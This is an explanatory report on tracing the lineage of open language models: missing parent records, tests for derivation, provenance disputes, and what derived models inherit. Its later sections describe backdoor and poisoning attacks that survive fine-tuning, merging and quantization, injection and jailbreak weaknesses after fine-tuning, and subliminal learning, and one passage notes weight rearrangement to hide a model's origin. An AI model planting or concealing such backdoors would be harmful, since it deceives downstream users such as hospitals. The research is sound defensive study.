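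The information people enter in the form is therefore mostly reliable, and the problem is the fields left blank. Some blanks are oversights. For example, Google's gemma-2b-it is a fine-tune of gemma-2b but has no link to it. Other blanks arise because the form has no suitable label. Converting a model to another file format is neither fine-tuning nor merging, and some uploaders who do this pick "fine-tune" because no option fits better.

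The gaps add up along a chain. If each link has a 0.685 chance of being on record, independently of the others, the chance that a chain of *n* links is complete is 0.685ⁿ:

- for the two links behind the hospital's file, 47%
- for three links, 32%
- for six links, 10%

Because the sample is so small, the true rate could be between about 63% and 74%, so the figure for three links could be between 25% and 41%.

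The assumption that links are recorded independently is weak. The same person often makes several links in a row, and some tools fill in the parent automatically, so complete records probably cluster together. Suppose half of all chains come from careful people who record 95% of links and half from careless people who record 42%. The average is still 68.5%, but now 47% of three-link chains and 37% of six-link chains are complete. In this example, a long chain is usually either well documented or poorly documented throughout, so a developer who finds one missing link will probably find others.

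Two other factors lower the figure. The audit covered popular models, whose makers have more reason to document them than the makers of obscure fine-tunes in the middle of a chain. The researchers could also find only the parents that someone had documented somewhere. Comparing models' weights can identify some of the undocumented ones.

Missing links also distort the map. A derived model with a blank form looks like a root or like a model with no relations, and a blank in the middle of a long chain splits it in two. If the audit's rates held for the whole hub, about 770,000 models, or 42% of the hub, would have had a parent in June 2025, compared with the 540,838 on record.

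### When a parent disappears

Records also disappear when people delete models. Chen and colleagues compared weekly snapshots of Hugging Face from March 12 to July 2, 2025, and found that people added 27,311 models and deleted 6,190 in an average week. Rahman and colleagues counted daily from late June to mid-July and found nearly the same rates.

Most deleted models had no recorded relatives. But 127 of the models deleted each week had children, and their removal left 528 models untraceable, about 7 for every 100 new derived models. At that rate, about 27,000 models would become untraceable each year.

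If the university group deleted its chatbot, the page for the hospital's 4-bit file might still name the chatbot, but the chatbot's own page, which named the company's base model, would be gone. Readers could then trace the file back only one step. Anyone who had an adapter for the chatbot but no copy of the chatbot would be unable to use the adapter. Chen and colleagues advise developers to keep a copy of any base model they rely on, if the licence allows it. They also want Hugging Face to store permanent snapshots of a model's whole ancestry, much as a lockfile does for packages.

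Changes are harder to notice than deletions. The researchers found 145,445 models that their makers had substantively changed after the first upload, but only 1,899 models used the Hugging Face field that points users to a newer version.

### Ancestors that the form has no label for

The four labels cover only descent through weights. HuggingGraph, the map by Rahman and colleagues, adds 68,634 datasets and links each one to the models trained on it and to other datasets that include or modify it. To fill gaps, they searched descriptions for phrases such as "fine-tuned from". If the direction of the links is ignored, 61% of the map's 402,654 nodes form a single connected group. Some families with unrelated roots are therefore connected through merges or shared data, and a fault in a popular dataset could appear in several of them.

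HuggingGraph's details are less reliable. In one group of 478 datasets, following the links from any dataset leads to all the others, so either new versions kept old names or some links are wrong. Two models, Mistral-7B-v0.1 and TinyLlama, top the list of datasets used to train the most models. HuggingGraph is therefore good evidence that datasets connect model families, but not a guide to which datasets matter most.

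The form also has no label for a model that wrote, graded or filtered another model's training data. In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) traced such links by hand for 15 well-known model families, using the developers' own publications. They recorded 2,778 dependencies, some of them nine steps from the finished model. The largest map is of OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its data and code as well as its weights. The institute trained the base model from scratch, so it has no parent under the hub's labels, but the map contains 681 models, datasets and other sources.

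Much of that size reflects how much was disclosed. Hong and colleagues found far less about companies that disclose less, and the map for GPT-4 has just 38 entries. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) used an AI agent to do the same task for four openly documented releases. The agent found 1,060 dependencies, including several that the models' developers had not known about. Adhikesaven and colleagues call the result a lower bound, since the agent could find only dependencies that someone had written down.

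### Is it dangerous to depend on a few base models?

Models with recorded relatives are concentrated in a few large clusters. In June 2025 the ten largest held 173,593 of these models, or 31%, while 80% of clusters had five members or fewer. Downloads are even more concentrated. Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that the 200 most popular of its more than 2 million models accounted for 49.6% of downloads.

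Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, has become the usual starting point for derived models. Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models in an August 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research. Qwen was gaining 180 to 210 derivatives a day. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 that month, according to Fortune (2026). Its figure may include every model with a Qwen tag, and Hugging Face had already counted over 200,000 of those in March.

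Even the lower number may overstate Qwen's lead. Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B had 63,077 children between them in June 2025, and if most are still online, they make up about 40% of the August total. Lambert and Brand avoid much of this problem by counting new derivatives each month and leaving out repackaged copies and models with five downloads or fewer. Qwen still leads by their count, so scripts don't explain its whole lead. Its share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while the share of Meta, which makes Llama, fell from a peak of 44% to 11%.

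A fault in a popular base model can reach thousands of models derived from it, but concentration does not by itself raise the expected number of faulty models. Suppose each base model has a 2% chance of a hidden fault that all its descendants inherit. The expected number of faulty models is 2,000 whether 100,000 models descend from one base or 10,000 descend from each of ten. With one base, there is a 2% chance that all 100,000 are faulty. With ten, there is an 18% chance that at least one family is faulty, but the other families are very likely sound. The single base is therefore worse for users who need another model to switch to, such as hospitals.

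However, one base is easier to inspect than ten. Suppose there is money for one thorough inspection that catches half of such faults, or for ten quick ones that each catch a tenth. The expected number of faulty models falls to 1,000 with one base, but only to 1,800 with ten. This is roughly why Chen and colleagues want monitoring to focus on the roots of large clusters. They also want checks at every later operation, because inspecting a root cannot catch a fault that somebody adds to a model derived from it.

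Repair is harder, because a fix to a base model reaches users of its descendants only after every maker in between has redone their own step. Many of those makers will have moved on, since interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face. Hugging Face cannot warn them all, because it can find a descendant three steps down only if all three links are on record. Concentration on a few base models is therefore an advantage before release, when one good inspection protects everyone downstream, but after release it mostly increases the number of models to repair.

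Qwen is a family of more than 460 models, and Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* notes that its influence "did not concentrate on any single version". A fault in one Qwen model won't necessarily appear in another, unless it came from data or earlier models that both share. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, this would affect everyone who planned to build on the next version, but copies already downloaded would keep working. Inspectors would also have to look beyond the original developers. The third-largest source of derivatives in the August report is Unsloth, a community account that republishes other developers' models in quantized and ready-to-train form, so a developer may well build on Qwen without downloading a file from Alibaba.

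## Testing whether one model was derived from another

In the audit of popular models on Hugging Face, only 68.5% of derived models had a correct record of their parent. A tester can often recover missing information from the models themselves, but how much depends on what the tester can access.

The hospital is in the easiest position because it can download the company's base model and compare those weights with the ones in its own file. A start-up might instead sell answers from a hosted chatbot that the company suspects is a fine-tune of its base model. The company has its own weights but can only send questions to the chatbot. If it sees only the answers that the start-up's customers post online, it can examine only that text.

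### Comparing two sets of weights

Training starts from random weights, and a fine-tuned model keeps traces of the ones its parent started from. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test based on these traces. Its null hypothesis, the assumption the test is meant to disprove, is that the two models' weights are statistically independent, as they are when each model started from its own random weights, even if both were trained on the same data.

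Similarity between two models does not prove that one was derived from the other, because nobody knows in advance how similar two unrelated models of the same design will be. The tester needs fair comparisons. Training the company's base model another 99 times would provide them for $99 million, but Zhu and colleagues get them for almost nothing.

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, each of which combines the layer's inputs into a single number and passes it on. If someone swaps units 5 and 900, together with all the weights leading into and out of them, the model gives the same answers. Random initialization and standard training both treat all positions alike, so the training run was just as likely to produce the reordered copy as the original.

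Suppose the tester wants to know whether model B is related to model A:

1. Measure how similar the weights of A and B are.
2. Shuffle A's hidden units at random and measure the similarity to B again. Do this for 99 shuffled copies.
3. Count the copies that are at least as similar to B as the original is, and call this number *k*. The p-value is (1 + *k*)/100.

If B is a fine-tune of A, unit 5 in B still resembles unit 5 in A, and shuffling the units destroys that resemblance. The unshuffled original therefore matches better than all 99 shuffled copies, which gives a p-value of 0.01. If the models are independent, the original is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 versions, so it ranks first only one time in a hundred. With 99 copies, the p-value cannot go below 0.01, however strong the resemblance.

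That is too coarse for searching a hub, because comparing the hospital's file with 500 unrelated models would produce about five false alarms on average. Zhu and colleagues also use a faster version, which pairs each hidden unit in A with a similar one in B and checks whether the pairs follow the original order. If the models are independent, the pairing is a random shuffle, and a standard formula gives the chance that a random shuffle would be so orderly. This version needs no copies, and its p-value can be as small as the evidence warrants.

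The researchers tried the tests on 21 models with the same design as Meta's Llama 7B. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the faster version gave negligible p-values for all of them. It gave no false positive for two models the researchers had trained on the same data from different random starts. It also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, to Llama 2. Comparing the models' outputs worked much worse. CodeLlama descends from Llama 2, but its outputs differed more from Llama 2's than the outputs of two independently trained models did.

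Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can rearrange its weights without changing its answers, and the test that gives exact p-values will then probably fail to detect the relationship. Zhu and colleagues offer a second test that lines up the hidden units before comparing them. It has no mathematical guarantee, but its output behaved like a p-value on the 141 unrelated pairs and was close to zero on all the related ones.

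### Which model came first

A tiny p-value shows that two models are related, but not how. The university group's chatbot might descend from the company's base model, or both might descend from a third model. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use another model from the same family to find the direction of descent.

A parent model and two of its fine-tunes can be treated as the corners of a triangle. Fine-tuning runs on different material usually move the weights in nearly unrelated directions, so the angle at the parent is close to 90 degrees. The angles at the two fine-tunes are therefore smaller, about 45 degrees each if both runs moved the weights equally far. To decide which of two models is the parent, the tester measures the angle at each and picks the model with the larger one. If the directions were completely unrelated and the distances equal, the cosine would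 be 0 at the parent and 0.71 at a fine-tune. Li and colleagues measured averages of 0.02 and 0.55.

Using one extra family member per decision, the method picked the right parent 95.3% of the time across 176 models from 16 families. Averaging over all available family members raised this to 99.4%. The method fails mainly when the child has moved much less from the parent than the extra family member has, which makes the angle at the child nearly as wide as the angle at the parent.

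The correct answers came from Hugging Face's records, a reasonable standard because people who declare a parent usually declare the right one. But nearly all the pairs linked a base model directly to a descendant, so the result gives little evidence of how well the method works in the middle of a long chain. The method also assumes the tester knows that one model in the pair is the other's parent. When Li and colleagues used it to distinguish parent-child pairs from siblings, accuracy fell to 82.4%, where guessing would give 50%.

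### Heavy retraining, pruning and merging

Ordinary fine-tuning barely changes the weights, so it is an easy case. The hardest retraining case in the first set of tests was Llemma, a mathematics model made by further training a descendant of Llama 2. It was trained on 750 billion more tokens than Llama 2, equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's own total, and the test still easily linked the two models. Other methods are less robust. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that two earlier weight-comparison methods gave clearly lower similarity for some extensively fine-tuned models.

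Pruning, which shrinks a model by deleting parts of it, makes derivation harder to test because the two sets of weights no longer have the same shape. In *AttnDiff* (2026), the same two kinds of weight comparison failed after aggressive pruning. A comparison of attention patterns, which show what parts of a text a model draws on at each step, still gave similarities of at least 0.98. The second test from Zhu and colleagues also works on pruned models and can identify the deleted parts. Meta had disclosed that it made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B. The test matched the smaller model's layers to the larger one's and showed that the 8,192 hidden units in the smaller model's first layer were spread across the original 14,336.

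Testing a merged model involves identifying its ingredients and their proportions, as well as its family. *modelDNA*, a free tool by two independent developers, samples the same positions in every model's weights. Because a merge is roughly a weighted average of its parents, the tool can solve for the proportions. For one merge with a published recipe of 36%, 34% and 30%, it recovered 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. However, the user has to supply the right candidates. When the developers listed a model's grandparents but left out its parent, the tool assigned 44% to a grandparent that was not an ingredient.

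The tool reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model and needs no special chip, so the hospital could use it. It named the correct parent for all 13 models in its main benchmark and raised no false alarm on 107 unrelated pairs, though with so few pairs the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 3%. Quantization does little to hide a model's parent. A 4-bit copy of a Mistral model scored 0.998 for similarity with its parent and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape. But rounding to 4 bits changes the weights about as much as light fine-tuning does, so the hospital could learn that its file descends from the company's base model without learning whether anyone had fine-tuned it.

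### Questioning a model whose weights are hidden

The company does not have the start-up's weights, so it cannot shuffle them. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of the training examples instead. A palimpsest is a parchment that someone has scraped and written on again, with the old writing still faintly visible. Later training similarly overwrites part of a language model's earlier training, so the model tends to assign slightly higher probability to examples from late in the run.

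The company takes a sample of its training examples, notes when each one appeared in training, and obtains the probability that the start-up's model assigns to each. It then tests whether later examples tend to have higher probabilities. Developers normally shuffle their data before training, which makes the order random. A model unconnected with the company's training run can therefore match that order only by chance, even if its makers trained on the same texts. This again gives an exact p-value.

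The effect is tiny, with correlations between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. Chance alone produces a correlation of around 1/√*n* for *n* examples. A real correlation of 0.01 is therefore no larger than the chance correlation with 10,000 examples, but ten times larger with a million. Some texts are easier to predict than others, and correcting for this by subtracting an unrelated model's scores cuts the number of queries needed by about a factor of ten.

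Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 29 derivatives of Pythia and 12 of OLMo, two families of models whose training order is public. For 25 of the Pythia derivatives, the p-value was at most one in 100 million. The other four were all of the smallest size tested, and three of them had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. All 12 OLMo derivatives gave p-values below one in 10,000. The results also suggest that Pythia-2.8b-deduped, which researchers often use to study training, was trained on the version of its dataset that still contained duplicates, contrary to its name and documentation.

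The main drawback is that only someone who knows the training order can run the test, and most developers keep that order secret. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of a harmless subset, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders can check a claim.

A tester without the order can compare the models' answers, but needs a good baseline. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena (2025) check whether a model agrees with its suspected parent on the next token more often than with any of a set of unrelated control models. When Li and colleagues ran this test on their 176 models, it found 146 of 160 true descendants and wrongly flagged one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. The controls matter because Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a parent and its child. Sorting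 models into families by their answers alone is much less reliable. In *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a model's nearest neighbour belonged to the same family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance.

### When only text is available

Text written by a model carries a fainter trace of the order in which the model saw its training data. One of two tests that Kuditipudi and colleagues tried counts how many eight-token sequences the text shares with each batch of training data, then checks whether later batches have more matches. They say the test needs several hundred thousand tokens, but their results suggest it needs more. With text from an unmodified Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.30 at 640,000 tokens and fell to 0.025 at 1.28 million. A test that needs this much text might help estimate how much of a whole website a model wrote, but it is no use for a single account.

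The other method needs far less text but far more computing. The company repeats the last part of its training run several times with the examples in a new order, then checks whether the suspicious text is more probable under the original model than under the retrained ones. With 640 tokens (about two of the chatbot's replies) from a seven-billion-weight OLMo model, the median p-value was 0.0014. These p-values are approximate, and results varied widely, partly because there were only two retrained models for comparison. If repeating the last 1% of the company's run costs $10,000, ten comparison models cost $100,000. In experiments with very small models, the method lost its power once the original had been fine-tuned on 1% as many documents as its first training run used.

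### Rebuilding a whole family by asking questions

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe et al., 2026) attempts to recover every link in a family of models without access to their weights. Fine-tuning a model on a task, such as translation, raises the probability it assigns to the examples it trained on, and its children inherit much of the increase. A child should therefore do better than its parent on exactly one task and about equally well on the rest. It should do better than its grandparent on two tasks, and better than a sibling on one task but worse on another. A program scores every possible link this way and finds the tree with the highest total.

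The researchers built 25 trees of seven or nine models each. Their main method identified the correct parent for 74% of models when tested with the training examples, and 56% with similar examples that the models had not seen. Choosing the base model as the parent every time would score 32%. A simpler variant reached 84% with the training examples but only 50% without them. Comparing the models' weights recovered every link in the same trees, but not which model was the parent. This gives a rough idea of how much accuracy a tester loses by having only the models' answers.

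Even these scores assume that the tester knows the base model and every task used, that no model is missing from the set, and that no models have been merged. Few model families on Hugging Face meet those conditions, so comparing weights remains the better choice for public models.

### Distillation

A distilled student copies none of its teacher's weights, so comparing weights more precisely will not reveal the link. Zhu and colleagues define the two models as independent, and *modelDNA* describes distillation as invisible to every method that compares weights. Such a method could connect the university group's chatbot to the company's base model, but not to the commercial model that wrote half the answers it was trained on. The chatbot still depends on the commercial model and can inherit traits from it.

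Evidence of distillation has to come from a model's behaviour. The test by Kuditipudi and colleagues might detect some distillation, since a student model is not independent of the training run that produced its teacher. A positive result therefore does not strictly prove that anyone copied weights.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, try to identify which model a student was distilled from. They collect answers from several possible teachers and measure the probability that the student assigns to each answer. These probabilities alone are misleading because some teachers produce text that is easy for any model to predict. The researchers therefore subtract the probabilities assigned by a version of the student from before the suspected distillation. The teacher whose answers show the largest increase is the likely source.

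They tried this on 19 students they had trained themselves, with four candidate teachers for each, and identified the right teacher every time. When they used the same probabilities without the earlier version, they identified one of the three true teachers about as often as by chance and never identified the other two.

The university group's chatbot would suit this test fairly well, because the company's base model can serve as the earlier version. The chatbot is still harder to test than the controlled cases. Each of those had a single teacher and distillation as the last step, whereas doctors wrote half of the chatbot's training answers. The company's base model is even harder to test, because its web crawl contained text from many unlabelled models and there is no earlier version from before it learned from them.

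### Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its open model Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), measures the spread of the weights in each layer's attention matrices, which gives each model a curve from its first layer to its last. The two models' curves had an average correlation of 0.927, while most other pairs of models fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

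Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the charge the next day, saying it had developed and trained Pangu independently, without building on another company's model (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). Some commenters on Chinese developer forums objected that the spread of the weights is not enough to show that the models are related (zhangxinyue, TMTPost, 2025).

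The objection is a serious one. A correlation of 0.927 is unusual among the twelve models in the paper's main comparison, but some pairs within the Qwen family also reached about 0.9, and twelve models are too few to show how often unrelated models would correlate that strongly. The method has no equivalent of the shuffled copies, so it yields no false-alarm rate. Yoon and colleagues show that the curves persist in several families with documented parentage, including one where Alibaba had rebuilt a small Qwen model in a design similar to Pangu's. But they also cite Pangu's reported 13 trillion tokens of training as evidence that the fingerprint persists through heavy retraining, which assumes that Pangu was derived from Qwen, the claim in dispute. The correlation is a good reason to investigate, but it is far from proof. Both models' weights were public, so a test that tolerates design changes,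 such as Zhu and colleagues' second test, would be a better way to check the claim.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

The software company Cursor launched its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026 without naming an outside base. A developer found evidence of one without statistical tests, by noticing an internal identifier in Cursor's responses that referred to Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor then acknowledged that it had started from Kimi, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*. Moonshot confirmed that Cursor had used the model under an authorized commercial partnership, so the complaint was about disclosure rather than theft.

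Cursor's Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the computing used to train Composer 2 went into its Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. If so, Cursor used three times as much computing as Moonshot had, compared with 37.5% extra training for Llemma. The amount of computing is a poor guide to how far the weights moved, so a test might still have linked the two models. But outsiders didn't have Composer's weights, so they would have had to rely on its answers, and only Moonshot was likely to have the training order needed for the stronger kind of query test.

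## What a derived model inherits from its parents

By comparing weights, the hospital can learn that its file descends from the company's base model, but not which properties the file inherited. A derived model inherits a property when its parent had the property and the child still has it without anyone training it in again. The chatbot inherited its English from the base model, because 100,000 medical exchanges are far too few to teach a language. A derived model can inherit faults in the same way.

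A bug in a program library is simpler than a fault inherited by a model. A release of Log4j either contained the faulty lookup or didn't, and upgrading to a repaired release removed it. A model can inherit a fault at full strength or in a weakened form, and some faults are clearer in the derived model than in its parent. Correcting the company's base model also doesn't change the chatbot, which has its own copy of all eight billion weights. The university group would have to fine-tune the corrected model, and the volunteer would have to quantize the result. As in merging, the group could instead add the difference between the corrected and old base models to the chatbot's weights. That might work for a small correction, but the group would have to test the result like any new model.

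Some faults, such as a file format that can run code when loaded, pass from a parent to a derived model as they would in ordinary software, but faults in the weights are harder to find.

### BadNets

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) first set out the danger of backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger. They used the term "model supply chain" for the way people find, download and retrain models. They trained a network to recognize US traffic signs and planted a backdoor triggered by a small sticker on the sign. The network classified 89.3% of ordinary photos correctly, against 90.0% for one trained without the backdoor, but it classified more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. It made the same mistake with a real stop sign near their office after they stuck a yellow Post-it note on it.

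They then simulated a user who downloads a backdoored network for US signs and retrains it to recognize Swedish signs, using only clean photos. As was common at the time, this user kept the early layers, which detect edges and shapes, and retrained the last three layers from scratch.

| The Swedish network's parent | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
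| Backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| US network with a strengthened backdoor | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The trigger lowers accuracy by 2.5 points even in the model derived from the clean network. The model derived from the backdoored network lost 13.3 points, so about 11 of those came from its parent. The paper's abstract gives a drop of 25%, which fits the strengthened backdoor and not the plain one. A user who tested the clean network and the plain backdoored one on photos without the trigger would have picked the backdoored one, since it scored slightly higher.

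The backdoor survived because the user never retrained the early layers. Some units in the last of these layers responded only to the trigger, and they still did so in the Swedish network.

Gu and colleagues also looked at the Caffe Model Zoo, which held 39 trained models and was the most popular source of them at the time. The published hash of one well-liked model did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments on the model's page mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues suspected that the owner had forgotten to update the hash.

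### Backdoors after fine-tuning, merging and quantization

Full fine-tuning can change every layer, so it should be more likely to weaken a backdoor than fine-tuning only some layers. But training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the training examples, and clean examples don't contain the trigger. Training on them therefore has little effect on the weights behind a backdoor, except mostly where the model also uses those weights for ordinary answers. Some backdoors should then fade and others last, and experiments have found both.

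*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tracked backdoors through the full training of small language models. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the data in the first training run, then trained the models in three more stages: fine-tuning on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. In a model with four billion weights, a backdoor with one kind of trigger worked in 92.0% of tests after fine-tuning and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With another kind of trigger, the rates were 13.1% and 10.5%.

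Those figures count a test as a success for the attacker if the planted output appeared at least once in 32 tries. If every try had the same chance, 8% per try would be enough to reach 92%. The success rate for a single try was therefore lower than the headline figure, though that may not matter to an attacker who can try repeatedly. Ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning. After the first training run, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

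Clean fine-tuning still takes little effort to try, and several groups have studied it as a remedy, according to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026). The same review cites *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors for writing insecure code stayed active through safety training. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes a backdoor designed to persist, which still worked every time after further training on a closely related task. A detector caught 99% of inputs containing the trigger but also flagged 10% of harmless inputs, which at the hospital would mean about 100 false alarms for every 1,000 ordinary questions.

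A backdoor in one parent can survive merging with clean models. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) lists such attacks on image and text classifiers. It also describes an attack in which each parent looks harmless and the backdoor appears only in the merged model. That attack requires control of all the parents, which is unlikely when a hobbyist merges models from strangers. Still, because it is possible, testing each parent separately cannot show that the merged model is free of backdoors.

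Quantization, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits, is a poor remedy for backdoors too. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) planted BadNets-type backdoors in image classifiers and then quantized the models. The backdoors still worked more than 99% of the time at 8 bits and more than 90% at 4 bits. Five detection methods all failed on the 8-bit models, but even at full precision they had detected backdoors in only two of the ten combinations of method and dataset. In *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), which tested models that read images as well as text, quantization either left the backdoor working or broke the model.

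*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated that a parent can also pass its tests at full precision while its quantized copy misbehaves. Rounding can store 0.18 and 0.23 as the same number, so two models that behave differently may have identical quantized copies. Even if the university group tested its chatbot thoroughly before the volunteer quantized it, those tests did not cover the file the hospital runs.

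In all these experiments the researchers planted the backdoor themselves, and some designed it to persist. The experiments are good evidence of what a determined supplier could do, but they don't show how many public models contain a backdoor.

### Weaknesses of parents and children on Hugging Face

Chen and colleagues, the Fudan group that mapped Hugging Face, looked at popular models that nobody had deliberately spoiled. They took 105 links between a parent and a child and ran three tests on the models at both ends:

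- **Hallucination:** how often a model makes things up when working from a news passage, over 10,000 passages.
- **Jailbreak:** how often a model goes along with a harmful request that it ought to refuse, over 520 requests.
- **Prompt injection:** how often a model obeys an instruction that someone has slipped into the text it is working on, over 4,900 cases.

Each score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is worse. Seventy-five of the links were fine-tunes. The table gives the median change from parent to child, with the range in brackets where the paper reports one. The ranges appear to leave out outliers.

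| Kind of fine-tuning | Links | Hallucination | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, on example answers | 19 | −0.06 (−0.21 to 0.07) | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.36) | +0.22 (0.16 to 0.36) |
| Adapters and similar | 16 | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.00) | −0.04 (−0.09 to 0.01) | 0.00 (−0.08 to 0.03) |
| Other or unclear | 40 | 0.00 | −0.02 | +0.11 |

The paper's summary says that full fine-tuning amplifies risks. Its figures support this for prompt injection, where the increase was uniform, but the other two medians fell slightly. (The paper's formula for the hallucination rate counts faithful passages. If that is more than a slip of the pen, hallucination rose.)

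The injection result matters to the hospital because its chatbot consults treatment guidelines. If someone inserted a sentence into a guideline telling the chatbot to mark every reply "routine", a chatbot with this weakness would be more likely to obey. One possible explanation, which Chen and colleagues did not test, is that fine-tuning on example answers largely teaches a model to follow instructions in its input, so a model that gets better at this may also become more likely to follow injected instructions.

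Adapters look much safer in this table, and the researchers recommend them where stability matters most. But the study compared existing models, and developers don't choose a method at random. Someone who wants a slight change of tone may train an adapter, while someone who wants a new kind of assistant may retrain all the weights. Separating the effect of the method from that of the purpose would require fine-tuning the same parents on the same data with both methods.

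The evidence on quantization comes from only four groups of models, each made up of a parent and its 8-bit, 4-bit and 2-bit copies. The 8-bit and 4-bit copies mostly scored close to the parent, especially in the two groups whose models have seven or eight billion weights, which is mildly reassuring for the hospital. Hallucination generally rose as the number of bits fell. The paper's summary says jailbreaks also rose, especially at 2 bits, but its results section describes a sudden drop in jailbreaks and injections at 2 bits, most clearly in two very small models. A likely reason for the drop is that 2-bit rounding damaged these models so badly that they could no longer carry out a harmful request, or perhaps any request.

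In eight merges, the merged models tended to match either their best or their worst parent on a given test, and seldom scored near the parents' average. One merge hallucinated about as much as its worst parent, while two others came close to their best. The results give no way to predict which parent a merge will match, so a cautious user should assume the worst parent's score until a test shows otherwise.

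Nearly all of this concerns a single step of derivation. The researchers also followed six longer chains and found mostly the same patterns, but six are too few to show whether small changes add up over many generations.

### Why safety training can wear off

Near the end of training, companies usually use further examples and rewards to teach a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests. Later fine-tuning can weaken those refusals even if the new data is harmless. Suppose the company's chatbot refused to say how many painkillers would kill someone. The university group's exchanges all pair a patient's question with a helpful answer, and many of the answers contain doses. Fine-tuning on them rewards the chatbot for answering questions about doses and never penalizes it for answering one it should refuse, so it may start to answer the question about painkillers.

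This may explain why safety training can fade while a backdoor persists. Safety training shapes how the model responds to requests, and answering ordinary medical questions uses much of that behavior, but those questions never include the backdoor's trigger.

The jailbreak column in the table is some of the most direct evidence from real models, and it is mixed. The largest increase was in a fully fine-tuned child, which complied with about 187 more of the 520 harmful requests than its parent. The median child complied with about 16 fewer. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier work by Kumar and others in which jailbreaks often became more successful after fine-tuning. The two findings could both hold if some popular derived models had received new safety training, or had parents with little safety training to lose. So a model can lose its safety training through full fine-tuning, but this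 is not the usual result among the most downloaded models, whose makers have more to spend on safety than a volunteer does.

Narrow training can also cause harm that seems unrelated to it. Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code became broadly misaligned, behaving badly on subjects other than code. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers have since seen this in several model families and sizes. It also mentions that models trained on outdated bird names sometimes began to answer like someone from an earlier century. Neither training set contained anything about the wider behaviour that changed.

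One proposed defence is to add a penalty during fine-tuning that keeps the child's answers close to the parent's. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that this has kept bad behaviour confined to the subject of the training data in some experiments. But the paper's own results show that keeping a child close to its parent can make another problem, subliminal learning, worse.

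### Subliminal learning

A student model trained on a teacher's text will naturally learn what the text contains. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also pick up a trait that the text doesn't mention, which they called subliminal learning. Their basic experiment has four steps:

1. Tell a model that it loves owls. This model is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything else.
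3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same base model on the remaining lists, without telling it to love owls.
4. Ask this student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names the owl. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports, however, that the preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In another control, Cloud and colleagues shuffled the teacher's numbers across all its replies, and the effect shrank sharply.

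A likely explanation is that the instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal state, which slightly changes the numbers it picks. A student with the same starting weights can imitate those picks by making the same shift, which also gives it the preference for owls. A model with different starting weights connects the numbers to something else. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this account. It tested whether pushing a model's internal state in one direction could produce each preference directly. When the push failed to produce a preference, as with raccoons and giraffes, subliminal learning failed too.

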